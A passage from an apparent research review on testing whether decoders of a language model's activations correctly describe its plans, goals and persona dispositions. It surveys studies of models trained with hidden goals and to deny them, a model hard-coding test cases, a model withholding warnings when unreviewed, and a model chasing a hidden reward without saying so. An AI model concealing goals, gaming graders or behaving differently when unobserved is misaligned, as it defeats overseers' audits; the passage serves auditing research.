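The steering overrode the rhyme, since "mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it". If the edit had replaced one plan for completing the couplet with another, one might expect the new ending to rhyme. A swap from "rabbit" to "habit" would be a better test, because either word could complete the couplet and each needs a different lead-in. The published example also provides little evidence about backward planning, because "His hunger was like a" stayed the same and "ferocious" doesn't lead to a mouse any better than "starving" does. The test that Maar and colleagues used could be applied to lines written under steering, by removing the first line and the last word and checking whether the remaining words favour "mouse".

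The choice of layer may also have affected the outcome. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation at the newline with one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier Anthropic work had located the plan. They suggest that in Opus the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

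Finally, the experiment tests only the words that the researchers edited. Descriptions of this poem also referred to earlier text that didn't exist, including the line "Here is a verse that's short and sweet". Successfully steering the model from "rabbit" to "mouse" doesn't make those references more credible.

### What a label for a plan needs

The label "plans to end with 'rabbit'" needs a position, a layer and the result of a causal test before anyone treats it as correct for an activation. The result should include how often changing the representation changed the later word, whether the words in between changed to fit the new word, and what happened after a random change of the same size.

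Without such a test, we could mistake the activations at the newline in Llama-3.1-70B for the model's plan. A decoder could correctly report the coming rhyme from them, and a probe would give the same result, but replacing them changed the rhyme in only 2% of lines.

Leaving out the position can mislead researchers too. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally reported a "planning site" in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B that seemed to replicate the Haiku result. The prompts ended just before the rhyme word, and the intervention worked only at their last token, where it can directly influence the next word. A correction in July 2026 renamed this a "commitment site" and stated that the newline had no effect in these models.

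A negative result also applies only to the position and intervention tested. If intervening at the newline has no effect, the model may hold the plan at another token, in several places at once, or in a form that the intervention didn't reach. So even if a decoder correctly finds no plan at one position, the model may still have one.

If the flag in the macro session was part of a plan, the activations at or before the flag should have represented the macros to come. Researchers could look for that representation and change it to represent a permitted method. If the model then dropped both the macros and the flag, and random changes did not have this effect, that would be good evidence that the flag was meant to hide the macros. If the macros disappeared but the flag stayed, the model would probably have declared its compliance either way.

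## Checking a description against a goal

A goal can outlast many plans, such as a plan to rhyme on "rabbit", which ends with the couplet. To check a decoded goal, researchers therefore have to observe the model as circumstances change. They also need a known goal to compare the description with, which they can provide by stating it in the prompt or training it into the model.

### Goals stated in the prompt

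A prompt often contains several goals. A user might want an email to their boss that is polite, gives the date of a meeting and doesn't reveal that the meeting is a surprise party. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) trained a verbalizer, also called PRISM, to list every such instruction. The verbalizer receives activations from one layer at the last 128 tokens of the model's response, but not the prompt or the activations at the prompt's tokens.

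Another language model, the judge, compares PRISM's list with a reference list. Coverage (Cvg) is the share of the reference instructions that PRISM recovered. The hallucination rate (Hall) is the share of PRISM's items that nothing in the prompt or response supports. After a supervised stage, reinforcement learning trains PRISM to increase

$$r = \mathrm{Cvg} - 0.4\,\mathrm{Hall} - P,$$

where $P$ is a penalty for lists much longer or shorter than the reference.

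Suppose PRISM lists "write to the boss", "be polite" and "keep it under 100 words" for the email. It has recovered two of the four instructions, and one of its three items is spurious, so the reward is $0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.33$, or about 0.37. Gressel and colleagues weight omissions more heavily because an auditor can see a spurious item but not a missing one. The missing items include the ban on revealing the party, which a monitor would care about most.

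The researchers tested PRISM on 1,000 prompts for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. A quarter were ordinary tasks, and a quarter added constraints of role, style or format. Another quarter gave the model a goal and told it to conceal that goal. The rest contained an instruction that an attacker might plant in a document or web page. For the last two groups, the researchers kept only cases in which the model obeyed.

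PRISM covered 77% of the instructions, with a hallucination rate of 2%. An activation oracle trained for the same model covered 54%. GPT-5.5, which read the response but had no access to the activations, covered 59%. On just the covert and planted instructions, PRISM recovered 76%, GPT-5.5 55% and the oracle 45%.

The lead over GPT-5.5 probably overstates what the activations contribute, because PRISM had trained on about 280,000 examples of this task, whereas GPT-5.5 was a general model prompted to do it. Gressel and colleagues also tried to find out where PRISM's information came from by keeping each response fixed but blocking its tokens from attending to the prompt while they collected the activations. Coverage fell to 54% overall, and from 65% to 33% on the prompts with covert goals. They treat this as a robustness test, since PRISM had never trained on such activations. Still, the drop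 suggests that PRISM was partly recovering the prompt indirectly, through information the response tokens had copied from it.

### Goals the model has but doesn't adopt

The reference lists come from the prompts, so they record the model's instructions rather than its behavior. Gressel and colleagues also ran PRISM on 1,500 harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak collection. Qwen complied with none of them, yet PRISM recovered 62% of the adversarial instructions. An item could therefore count as correct even when the model was refusing that instruction.

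Under the definition given earlier, a represented goal has to select the model's actions, so information about a goal is not enough. Calling a goal that meets this condition "adopted" is useful because a decoder can name a goal correctly without showing that the model has adopted it.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, measured how much the two can differ. In each test message, a user shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The message always ends the same way ("Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."), and only the sentence before this ending shows which the user wants. Kwon trained a probe on the activation just before the model's reply.

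In all six models tested, the probe distinguished the two wishes perfectly at its best layer, even in phrasings absent from its training data. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance on the same phrasings. Only the users who wanted criticism had made an explicit request, so the probe could have been detecting the request instead of the wish. When both kinds of user made a request, the probe still scored 90 to 100% in four models, compared with 69% for the word-counting classifier. When neither stated a wish and the model had to infer it, for instance from a remark that the object was a birthday present, the probe scored 87 to 95%, compared with 65% for the classifier.

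The models' replies were less reliable. The table shows how often they left out unrequested feedback when users wanted recognition, first without steering and then with steering towards recognition. Each figure comes from 60 messages.

| Model | Normal reply | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
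| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

So in three models the user's wish was clearly present in the activations, but the reply went against it more than a third of the time. Kwon interprets the steering results as recovering an intent that the model represents but doesn't use. In the two smaller Qwen models, none of 48 random directions of the same size had as strong an effect. But the same steering suppressed criticism that users had asked for, from 77% of replies to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in the other. Kwon argues that the direction is nearly unrelated to one fitted to feedback alone, but such a large side effect makes it doubtful that steering simply restored attention to the user's wish. The mismatch between the probe's results and the replies doesn't depend on Kwon's interpretation of the steering.

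The wish in this experiment is the user's, like the signed commit in the credentials session. If a decoder returned "wants the birdhouse celebrated", that description would be right about the user but, in Llama's case, often wrong about what the model was going to do.

Showing that a model has adopted a goal takes a further test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran one on a prompt with two conflicting goals. The user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Without the formula, Opus always gave an odd number. With it, Opus almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. A decoder that listed both goals would have perfect coverage, but only the reward explains the even answers. Two results support that explanation. Even answers became more common when the formula offered a larger reward, and the edit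 from "rewarded" to "penalized" mentioned earlier produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. However, small changes to the prompt alter the behaviour, and it apparently doesn't replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

Gressel and colleagues suggest improving their own labels in a similar way, by marking each instruction as followed, refused or ignored and adding any subgoals that emerge during the response. The labels would then better reflect which goals the model adopted, although a model can also comply with an instruction by accident.

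### A model trained to please its graders

When the prompt states the goal, a decoder can do well by recovering the prompt's text. To prevent this, researchers train a goal into the model and then give it prompts that don't mention the goal.

The best-known example is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and co-authors built in 2025. Its planted goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training in place of human raters. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study that supposedly found 52 preferences shared by all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why. It also showed preferences that this training had never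 reinforced, which is good evidence that it had adopted the goal, because learning 47 separate habits would not explain the additional preferences.

Anthropic had four teams of researchers investigate the model without knowing its goal, and three found it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the job to an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could chat with the model. In some runs it could also search the training data or use an NLA or a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into a large set of features).

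To win, the agent had to do more than notice the chocolate; its report had to show that the model had learned about its biases as a documented flaw in reward models. The agent could name the Oxford study, find training documents that described the biases, or give internal evidence that the model classed its own behaviour as reward-model bias. Anthropic reports that agents without training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked the model for a recipe, got one containing chocolate, and found a phrase like "known reward model biases" in the decoded descriptions.

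This is probably the best evidence that an NLA can help to uncover a hidden goal, but the criterion tests for knowledge rather than a goal. A model could know that its habits match a published list of biases without aiming to exploit them. The aim is credible here because of how the model was trained and how it behaved on the preferences left out of that training, and the decoded phrase adds little to that evidence.

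The NLA may also have detected only out-of-place chocolate in the activation and added the reward models from what its weights had already learned. It started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had been trained on the Oxford documents, although the NLA's own training data didn't include them. But an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases and not reward models, while the successful one read a layer just before the midpoint. If both started from the same weights, the difference suggests that the earlier activations contained something about reward models that the later ones lacked.

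NLAs improved agents' ability to connect odd behaviours to a common cause, but didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. When agents could search only the collection that contained the Oxford documents, ordinary searching worked well and NLAs added nothing.

### AuditBench

A single planted goal is a narrow test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it and half from documents that described it. All were then trained not to admit to it, using either a milder or a stronger method. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this further training and about 2% after the stronger method.

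An agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool and finished each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if a classifier judged that at least one guess captured the planted behaviour. For example, the agent could correctly guess that a model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, without having to say why. Most of the 14 behaviours are closer to dispositions than to goals. One model flatters everyone, and another becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. Only a few of the behaviours' descriptions include an aim, such as making users emotionally attached.

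With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Activation oracles were among the best of the tools that look inside the model, but they helped mainly on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession. There they beat chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Their most striking success was on a model that expresses scepticism about AI regulation, which the agent identified in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle and 1 of 16 without. With tools that automatically try many varied prompts, the agent identified it in 15 of 16 runs without access to activations. One of these tools, which has the model continue pieces of raw text, was the best overall, with a 58% success rate. On the models with the stronger training, tools that look inside the model lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

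These rates measure the decoder and the agent together, so a run can fail even when the decoder's description is accurate. In one case, the planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test cases. A sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. The benchmark's tools didn't include an NLA, so we can't tell from it whether the NLA result on Haiku extends to other planted behaviours.

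### Whether planted goals are too easy to find

A model trained intensively on one narrow thing may represent that thing almost everywhere. Minder and co-authors found in 2025 that simple comparisons of activations before and after such training could reveal its subject. If narrow training has this effect, a decoder might do well on planted goals and badly on goals that emerge gradually from ordinary training.

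*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares methods on models trained to give bad advice, like those in the earlier oracle tests. NLAs scored within half a grade point of activation oracles on average, and well above methods that only talk to the model. But a method that works directly on the difference in activations, and needs no training, beat both. Because such a simple method did best, a good score on these models is weak evidence that a verbalizer could find a less conspicuous goal.

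The models that Karvonen and colleagues tested had ordinary chat in their fine-tuning data to reduce this problem. Including chat makes the test fairer but can also weaken what was planted, as it did with the bad-advice models.

How a behaviour is planted matters as much as the amount of data. The tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested had an average success rate of 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession. Continuing raw text worked in 87% of runs on the easiest group, presumably because those models had learned their behaviour from documents. On the hardest group, no tool beat chat by more than about two percentage points. A ranking of decoders based on one kind of planted model may not hold for another, and nobody knows which kind most resembles a model that picked up a goal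 by accident.

Even with the same planting method, the result depends on which layer and token position the decoder reads. Bazzani and Mossing ran an NLA on models that hide a secret word. For six of the words, the NLA named the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. It also named the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else.

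### When the trainer's description is wrong

Checking a description against a planted goal assumes that the researchers know what goal the model has. They know what goal they trained for, but the model may have learned only part of it, or a different one.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) took AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, filtered them by how clearly each showed its documented behaviour, and ran their experiment on seven. If a model has failed to learn its documented behaviour, a decoder that finds no sign of that behaviour is right, but the benchmark would count its answer as wrong.

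A model can also learn something broader than its label. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned a small share of the adjustable weights in each of the seven models on examples of a related behaviour. For the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed safety checks and urged companies to release advanced AI quickly. Before this training, neither this model nor the original Qwen3-14B often gave such answers, but the planted model learned to give them more readily than the original did. It may have acquired a general hostility to restraint in AI, or it may just have been more familiar with the topic. If the hostility was general, "wants AI development to go faster" would describe the model better than its official label, but a strict grader would still reject that description.

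Sometimes the training data contains a mistake. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some of their models continued past the end of an answer and invented the user's next message. This happened in about 20% of the transcripts they sampled, nearly all from models with the stronger training against confession. They traced it to a bug that had put user messages where the assistant's replies belonged, then corrected the data and retrained the models. Before the correction, a decoder could have correctly described a model as about to write the user's next message and received no credit.

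These problems are reasons to test the planted behaviour before testing the decoder. The main advantage of planting is still that the answer is fixed before anyone reads a description. With an ordinary model, an investigator reads "trick to obscure intent" first and then looks for support, and can usually find some if the account of the model's motives is flexible enough. Goal-directedness scores computed from behaviour might one day supply labels for goals that nobody planted, but for now only planted goals have an answer set in advance.

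Planting can also rule out correct answers that come only from reconstructing the input text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) points out that the secret word never appears in the text that the activations come from, so an oracle that only reconstructs this text must get the answer wrong. Some of the wrong answers were words copied from the prompt or from the question to the oracle.

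Researchers can also build pairs of models that look alike from outside, and Kane and colleagues made five. In one pair, a model left out warnings about obvious dangers only when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer, while its partner always gave the warnings. Ten attempts to draw out the hidden behaviours produced them at indistinguishable rates in the models trained to have them and in their partners. A decoder that could distinguish such models by their activations on the same text would have to be using something other than the text.

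Researchers could train a similar pair of models for the macro flag. One would train with many different graders, so that only passing the check was rewarded. The other would learn, without a grader, to copy scripts that open with a false declaration. Before using a decoder, researchers would confirm that the first model switches to another disguise when the grader ignores variable names and that the second keeps writing the flag. If the decoder then returned "trick to obscure intent" for both models, it would be inferring the motive from the script.

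## Checking a description against a persona's dispositions

Suppose a user shares a poem, the model praises it, and a decoder returns "intends to flatter the user". The model may be aiming for a good rating, or the assistant character may praise nearly everything people show it. Testing for such a habit requires many conversations, as well as a decision about whether the habit belongs to the model or the character.

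### The characters a model can play

Before a model becomes an assistant, it learns to continue text by and about all sorts of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model needs some representation of what David believes and wants. The paper calls the characters that a model learns to simulate personas. On its account, later training mostly selects and refines one persona, the assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

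In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use "persona" more narrowly, for a stable set of dispositions that recurs across contexts and makes sense as a character. A model can speak as Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona in this sense. They describe work in which the assistant still refused harmful requests when asked to play Voldemort, while a model pushed more deeply into the character did not. A trait decoded during role-play could therefore belong to the role or to the assistant playing it.

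### Persona vectors

The usual way to find a trait in a model's activations is the persona vector, which Chen and co-authors introduced in 2025. For flattery, the model answers questions under instructions to flatter and again under instructions not to. In the notation of Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, the vector for trait $t$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x \in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x \in D_t^-} h_\ell(x).$$

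Here $D_t^+$ is the set of responses that show the trait, $D_t^-$ is the set that don't, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the average activation over the tokens of response $x$. The vector is the difference between the two sets' average activations. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes the original procedure. For each trait, a language model wrote five pairs of opposed system prompts and forty questions, half for building the vector and half for evaluating it. The researchers sampled ten responses to each combination and kept those that a judge model scored as matching the instructions.

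Researchers predict a trait by computing how far a new activation points along the trait's vector, and they can also use the vector to steer the model. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chen and co-authors used vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination to predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced.

However, the method doesn't separate a disposition from a goal. The model produces the responses in $D_t^+$ while following an instruction to flatter, which is a goal stated in the prompt. The vector may therefore reflect the instruction, the manner of speaking, or both. If a decoder's description "intends to flatter" only tracks this vector, it is ambiguous in the same way.

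Zeng and colleagues computed vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They steered the models with each vector at several strengths, and a judge scored how strongly the responses showed the trait, from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and the strongest steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if it scored below 70 without steering and steering added at least 10 points. All nine traits about carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Sycophancy was among the traits that steering increased most, so a model can have a direction that produces flattery when used for steering, even if the model seldom flatters without it.

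Failing to find a direction for a trait is poor evidence that the model can't show it. The safety-trained gpt-oss-20b refused to write "evil" examples, so $D_t^+$ was empty and the method produced no vector. But a vector from a fine-tuned copy of the model worked in the original.

An average score also doesn't show how often a trait appears. An average of 30 for flattery could mean slight flattery in every reply or heavy flattery in a few. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports both average scores and the share of responses that score at least 50. That share is closer to what "tends to flatter" implies.

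### The direction for the assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that represents the assistant as a whole. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost". Five system prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 responses per role, and a judge removed those in which the model didn't take on the role. The models also answered the same questions as themselves. The Assistant Axis is

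$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \bar h_r,$$

where $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation for the ordinary assistant, $\bar h_r$ is the average for role $r$, and $R$ is the set of roles that the model fully adopted.

Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, Qwen 3 32B normally named the Alibaba lab that developed it. With steering, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Ordinary conversation could also move the models along the axis. They stayed close to the assistant during coding and writing help, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

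Lu and colleagues tested whether this position predicts behaviour by combining the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening exchanges. They followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions and measured how often the model gave a harmful answer. Position in the first exchange correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation. Position predicts no better than this partly because the axis measures distance from the assistant, not which persona has replaced it. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Position also affects behaviour. Preventing activations from falling below a chosen point on the axis cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

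Beckmann and Butlin steered Qwen 3 32B towards the assistant persona only while it wrote its replies, in a conversation that led it to claim to be conscious when it wasn't steered. Its activations on the user's messages hardly changed. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the same direction to represent the user during those messages. If so, a persona decoded from those activations might be the user's. The experiment is preliminary and used a single conversation.

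### Preferences that come with a character

If personas carry dispositions, training that changes one character should change others less. *Story Imprinting* (2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. In its fine-tuning data, when someone told the human characters not to do something, the helpful ones started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. In ordinary chats afterwards, the assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit more often. When a system prompt called up an unhelpful persona instead, the dismissive characters had more influence.

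Preferences can transfer in a similar way. In another experiment, characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested they disliked the work. They never said so, and the researchers removed stories in which the narration stated a preference. After training on these stories, the assistant was less likely to choose a spreadsheet task over giving emotional support. A preference that governs choices is closer to a goal than a habit of mentioning bees is. Still, the assistant only had to state a choice, so the result doesn't show that it would go out of its way to avoid spreadsheets.

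The paper suggests that its results may conflict with the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues expect training to make the assistant more like whoever would give the response in the training data. A person can write a story about a bad adviser on request without being one, yet the assistant took on traits of characters in the stories it wrote.

### Counting instead of judging one case

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) gives a definition that makes a disposition measurable. The expected expression of persona $p$ is

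$$E_p(c,x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,c)}\,[s_p(x,y)],$$

where $c$ is the system prompt, $x$ is a question that gives the persona a chance to show itself, $y$ is a response sampled from the model $\pi$, and $s_p$ is a score. If $s_p$ is 1 for a flattering reply and 0 for any other, this is the probability of flattery on one question. The disposition is the average over many questions, and the ground truth for "tends to flatter" is an estimate of that average with an error bar.

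To invent an example, suppose 50 users each show the assistant a different mediocre poem and it flatters 10 of them. The estimated rate is 20%, with an approximate 95% interval of

$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{50}} \approx 0.20 \pm 0.11.$$

The true rate of flattery is plausibly anywhere from 9% to 31%. Frank criticism of the next user's work wouldn't refute the description, because at a rate of 20%, four in five conversations would go that way. Even five frank replies in a row would happen about a third of the time. A single flattering reply is equally weak evidence for the description.

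This formula is unreliable for rare behaviour. If the assistant flatters in none of 50 conversations, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if flattery were impossible. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, runs from 0 to about 7%.

A claim about the assistant in particular also needs a comparison with other characters. If the assistant flatters 10 users in 50 and the other characters flatter 5 in 50, the difference is 10 percentage points, give or take 14, which is too uncertain to show that the assistant differs from them. With 200 conversations on each side and the same rates, the margin of error falls to 7 points and the difference becomes credible.

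These calculations assume that the conversations are independent. Ten replies to each of five poems would therefore tell us less than one reply to each of fifty poems. In one experiment in *Story Imprinting*, for example, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories, of which 100 showed a helpful character giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user, compared with 0.9% after training on harmless stories alone. Each model had 720 such conversations, but they covered only 12 scenarios, so they measure the rate in those scenarios much more precisely than the rate for advice in general.

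The same assistant never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite. A test set of polite users would miss the disposition, and one with a rude user in every ten conversations would show a rate of about 1.6%. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a harmful disposition can stay dormant under standard tests until a trigger activates it. A rate therefore means little without a description of the situations it covers. For example, "flatters people" might hold 20% of the time, while "flatters people who say they are nervous about their work" holds 60% of the time.

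A model's answers to questions about its own character are unreliable, though asking for them would be less work. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in tasks. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from humans, where chance would give 50%.

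### Does the intent belong to the model or the persona?

So far the tendency to flatter has belonged to the assistant, but some people would attribute the intent to the model underneath. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own aims that wears the assistant as a mask. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the assistant as a simulation and has no aims. In an intermediate view, a simple "router" in the model selects which persona to play. A router trained to keep users engaged could switch between personas until one succeeded, even if no persona cared about engagement.

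Their example of deception shows why this matters for a decoder. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Bob honestly doesn't know what happened, so a decoder that reported "unaware of the result" would describe him correctly. The system as a whole would still be concealing information it could have given, and the only evidence of the concealment would be in the switch from Alice to Bob.

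The evidence on whether a single agent lies behind a model's personas is mixed. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides between a probability problem, which the assistant likes, and a request for help with poisoning a city's water, which it dislikes. The model completed the message with the outcome that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, the model from before assistant training typically chose the outcome the assistant prefers about 50% of the time. The assistant's preferences thus affected text that the assistant wasn't writing. This could mean that the model itself has acquired those preferences, or that the assistant's traits affect everything the model writes. However, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann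 and colleagues, 2026) found that its preference probe changed sign under an evil persona, and it found no clear evidence of a preference common to all personas. This counts somewhat against a single agent behind the personas, though a probe could miss one.

Beckmann and Butlin defend three candidates for what has mental states, if anything does: the model as it runs in one conversation, the part of that conversation in which one persona is active, and the mechanisms that produce a persona wherever it appears. They don't choose among the three, and each candidate requires different test prompts.

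| Who has the intent | Prompts that belong in the test set |
|---|---|
| The model | Conversations with the assistant, conversations with other characters, and text outside any conversation |
| The assistant, wherever it appears | Many separate conversations with the assistant, with other characters only for comparison |
| The model in one conversation | Reruns and follow-up questions from that conversation |
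| One persona within one conversation | Reruns and follow-up questions from the stretch in which that persona is active |

If the assistant flatters 10 of 50 users and other characters together flatter none of 50, the rate is 20% for the assistant and 10% for the model across that mix of characters. A description of flattery could therefore pass a 15% threshold for the assistant but fail it for the model. The model's rate also depends on how often the test includes each character, and there is no obvious correct mix.

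Restricting the test to the assistant persona is also difficult, because the model may drift from that persona during a conversation. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations and found substantial drift in some of them during long coding sessions. Researchers could use the Assistant Axis to exclude replies in which the model has drifted. But if flattering an upset user is part of what causes the drift, this would exclude much of the flattery and make the assistant look more candid than its users find it.

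## Manipulations that separate the four

Suppose a decoder returns "intends to flatter the user" for a reply about a poem, and steering against the corresponding direction makes the model more critical. The direction affects the reply, but steering could have the same effect whether the model had planned this particular compliment, was aiming for a good rating, or was playing a character who praises everyone.

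*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a similar problem in research on learned helplessness. Dogs that had received shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades, the usual explanation was that the dogs had learned nothing they did mattered. A rival explanation was that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that animals able to end the shocks learn to suppress this passivity. Both explanations predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment, so more experiments of that kind couldn't settle the question.

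Researchers silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that were ending shocks by turning a wheel. If the suppression depends on this region, as the rival explanation holds, these rats should later be passive. Under the older explanation, they should behave like other rats that had control. A day later, in a new escape task, they were as passive as rats that had never had control. Testing a decoded intention likewise requires an experiment whose predicted result differs among the four referents.

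### What should change and what should stay

The table lists five manipulations and how each should affect a referent that the model really has. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue from there.

| Manipulation | Anticipated output | Current plan | Represented goal | Persona disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill a different output | Changes to fit the new text | Changes, unless the model steers back to it | Stays, and the model works towards it from the new text | Stays |
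| Block the planned route | Changes | Changes to another route | Stays | Stays |
| Change what is rewarded | Changes if the model is after the reward | Changes if the model is after the reward | An aim to score well stays | Stays |
| Make the outcome worthless | Changes if the output served that outcome | Ends | Stops selecting actions | Stays, so a habit continues |
| Swap the persona | Often changes | Stays if it serves a goal from the prompt | Stays if it came from the prompt, but may go if it came from the character | Changes |

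No single manipulation separates all four. Blocking the route separates a plan from a goal, and making the outcome worthless separates a goal from a habit. A plan and a forecast tend to change together, so telling them apart requires altering the representation itself, as in the rhyming experiments.

In the poem example, a researcher could prefill the reply with "The second verse doesn't work". If the model had only predicted that it would write praise, it should keep criticising. If it has the goal of getting a good rating, it should return to pleasing the user, perhaps by calling the verse a small flaw in a wonderful poem. The decoder has to run on tokens after the prefill to detect any change, because later text can't alter the activations at earlier tokens.

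Some preferences survive a prefill. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven rewordings. They then prefilled reasoning or answers that favoured the other option. When they prefilled Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning, it abandoned the prefilled position 49% of the time. All the models were far more likely to abandon a prefill that opposed their usual choice than one that agreed with it, so they weren't just contradicting every prefill. The surviving preferences look more like dispositions than goals, since each model only had to state a preference it already stated consistently.

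A plan may also leave traces after a prefill. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave Llama-3.1-70B open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Over 50 runs of each request, the answers from the version trained as an assistant covered far fewer topics than the base version's, which suggests that the assistant version's topic was largely fixed before its first word. They then prefilled the assistant version's answer with a different topic, such as haggis. For the next few hundred tokens, its predictions were less certain than when the user had asked for haggis. The base version showed the opposite pattern.

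The user could block the route, for example, by asking only for a list of the poem's faults. A model with the goal of getting a good rating might then call every fault minor. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) used a related test in which models had to build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed at a set height. Trying again is some evidence of a goal, but the original route was still open, so a model could also have rebuilt the tower by repeating its earlier actions. Removing one of the actions would be a stricter test. The new route must also be within the model's ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) handles this by changing the layout of a grid world while keeping its difficulty the same.

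A researcher could change what is rewarded by telling the model that raters now prefer frank criticism. A model that praises to get good ratings should then become critical, while one that praises by habit should continue. However, the statement may also act as an instruction to be frank.

### Making the outcome worthless

Animal psychologists have a standard method, called outcome devaluation, for telling whether an action is goal-directed or habitual. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the researchers then make the food unappealing, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count how often it presses. A rat that was pressing to get the food presses less, but one that was pressing out of habit keeps going. The lever delivers no food during this final test, because otherwise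 the rat could learn that pressing now brings something unpleasant, and even a habit would fade.

For the poem, the researcher could tell the model that nobody will record a rating for this conversation. The message should mention neither praise nor criticism, so that the model has to infer that flattery can no longer earn it a good rating. If it keeps flattering at the same rate over many conversations, it probably wasn't doing so to get a good rating.

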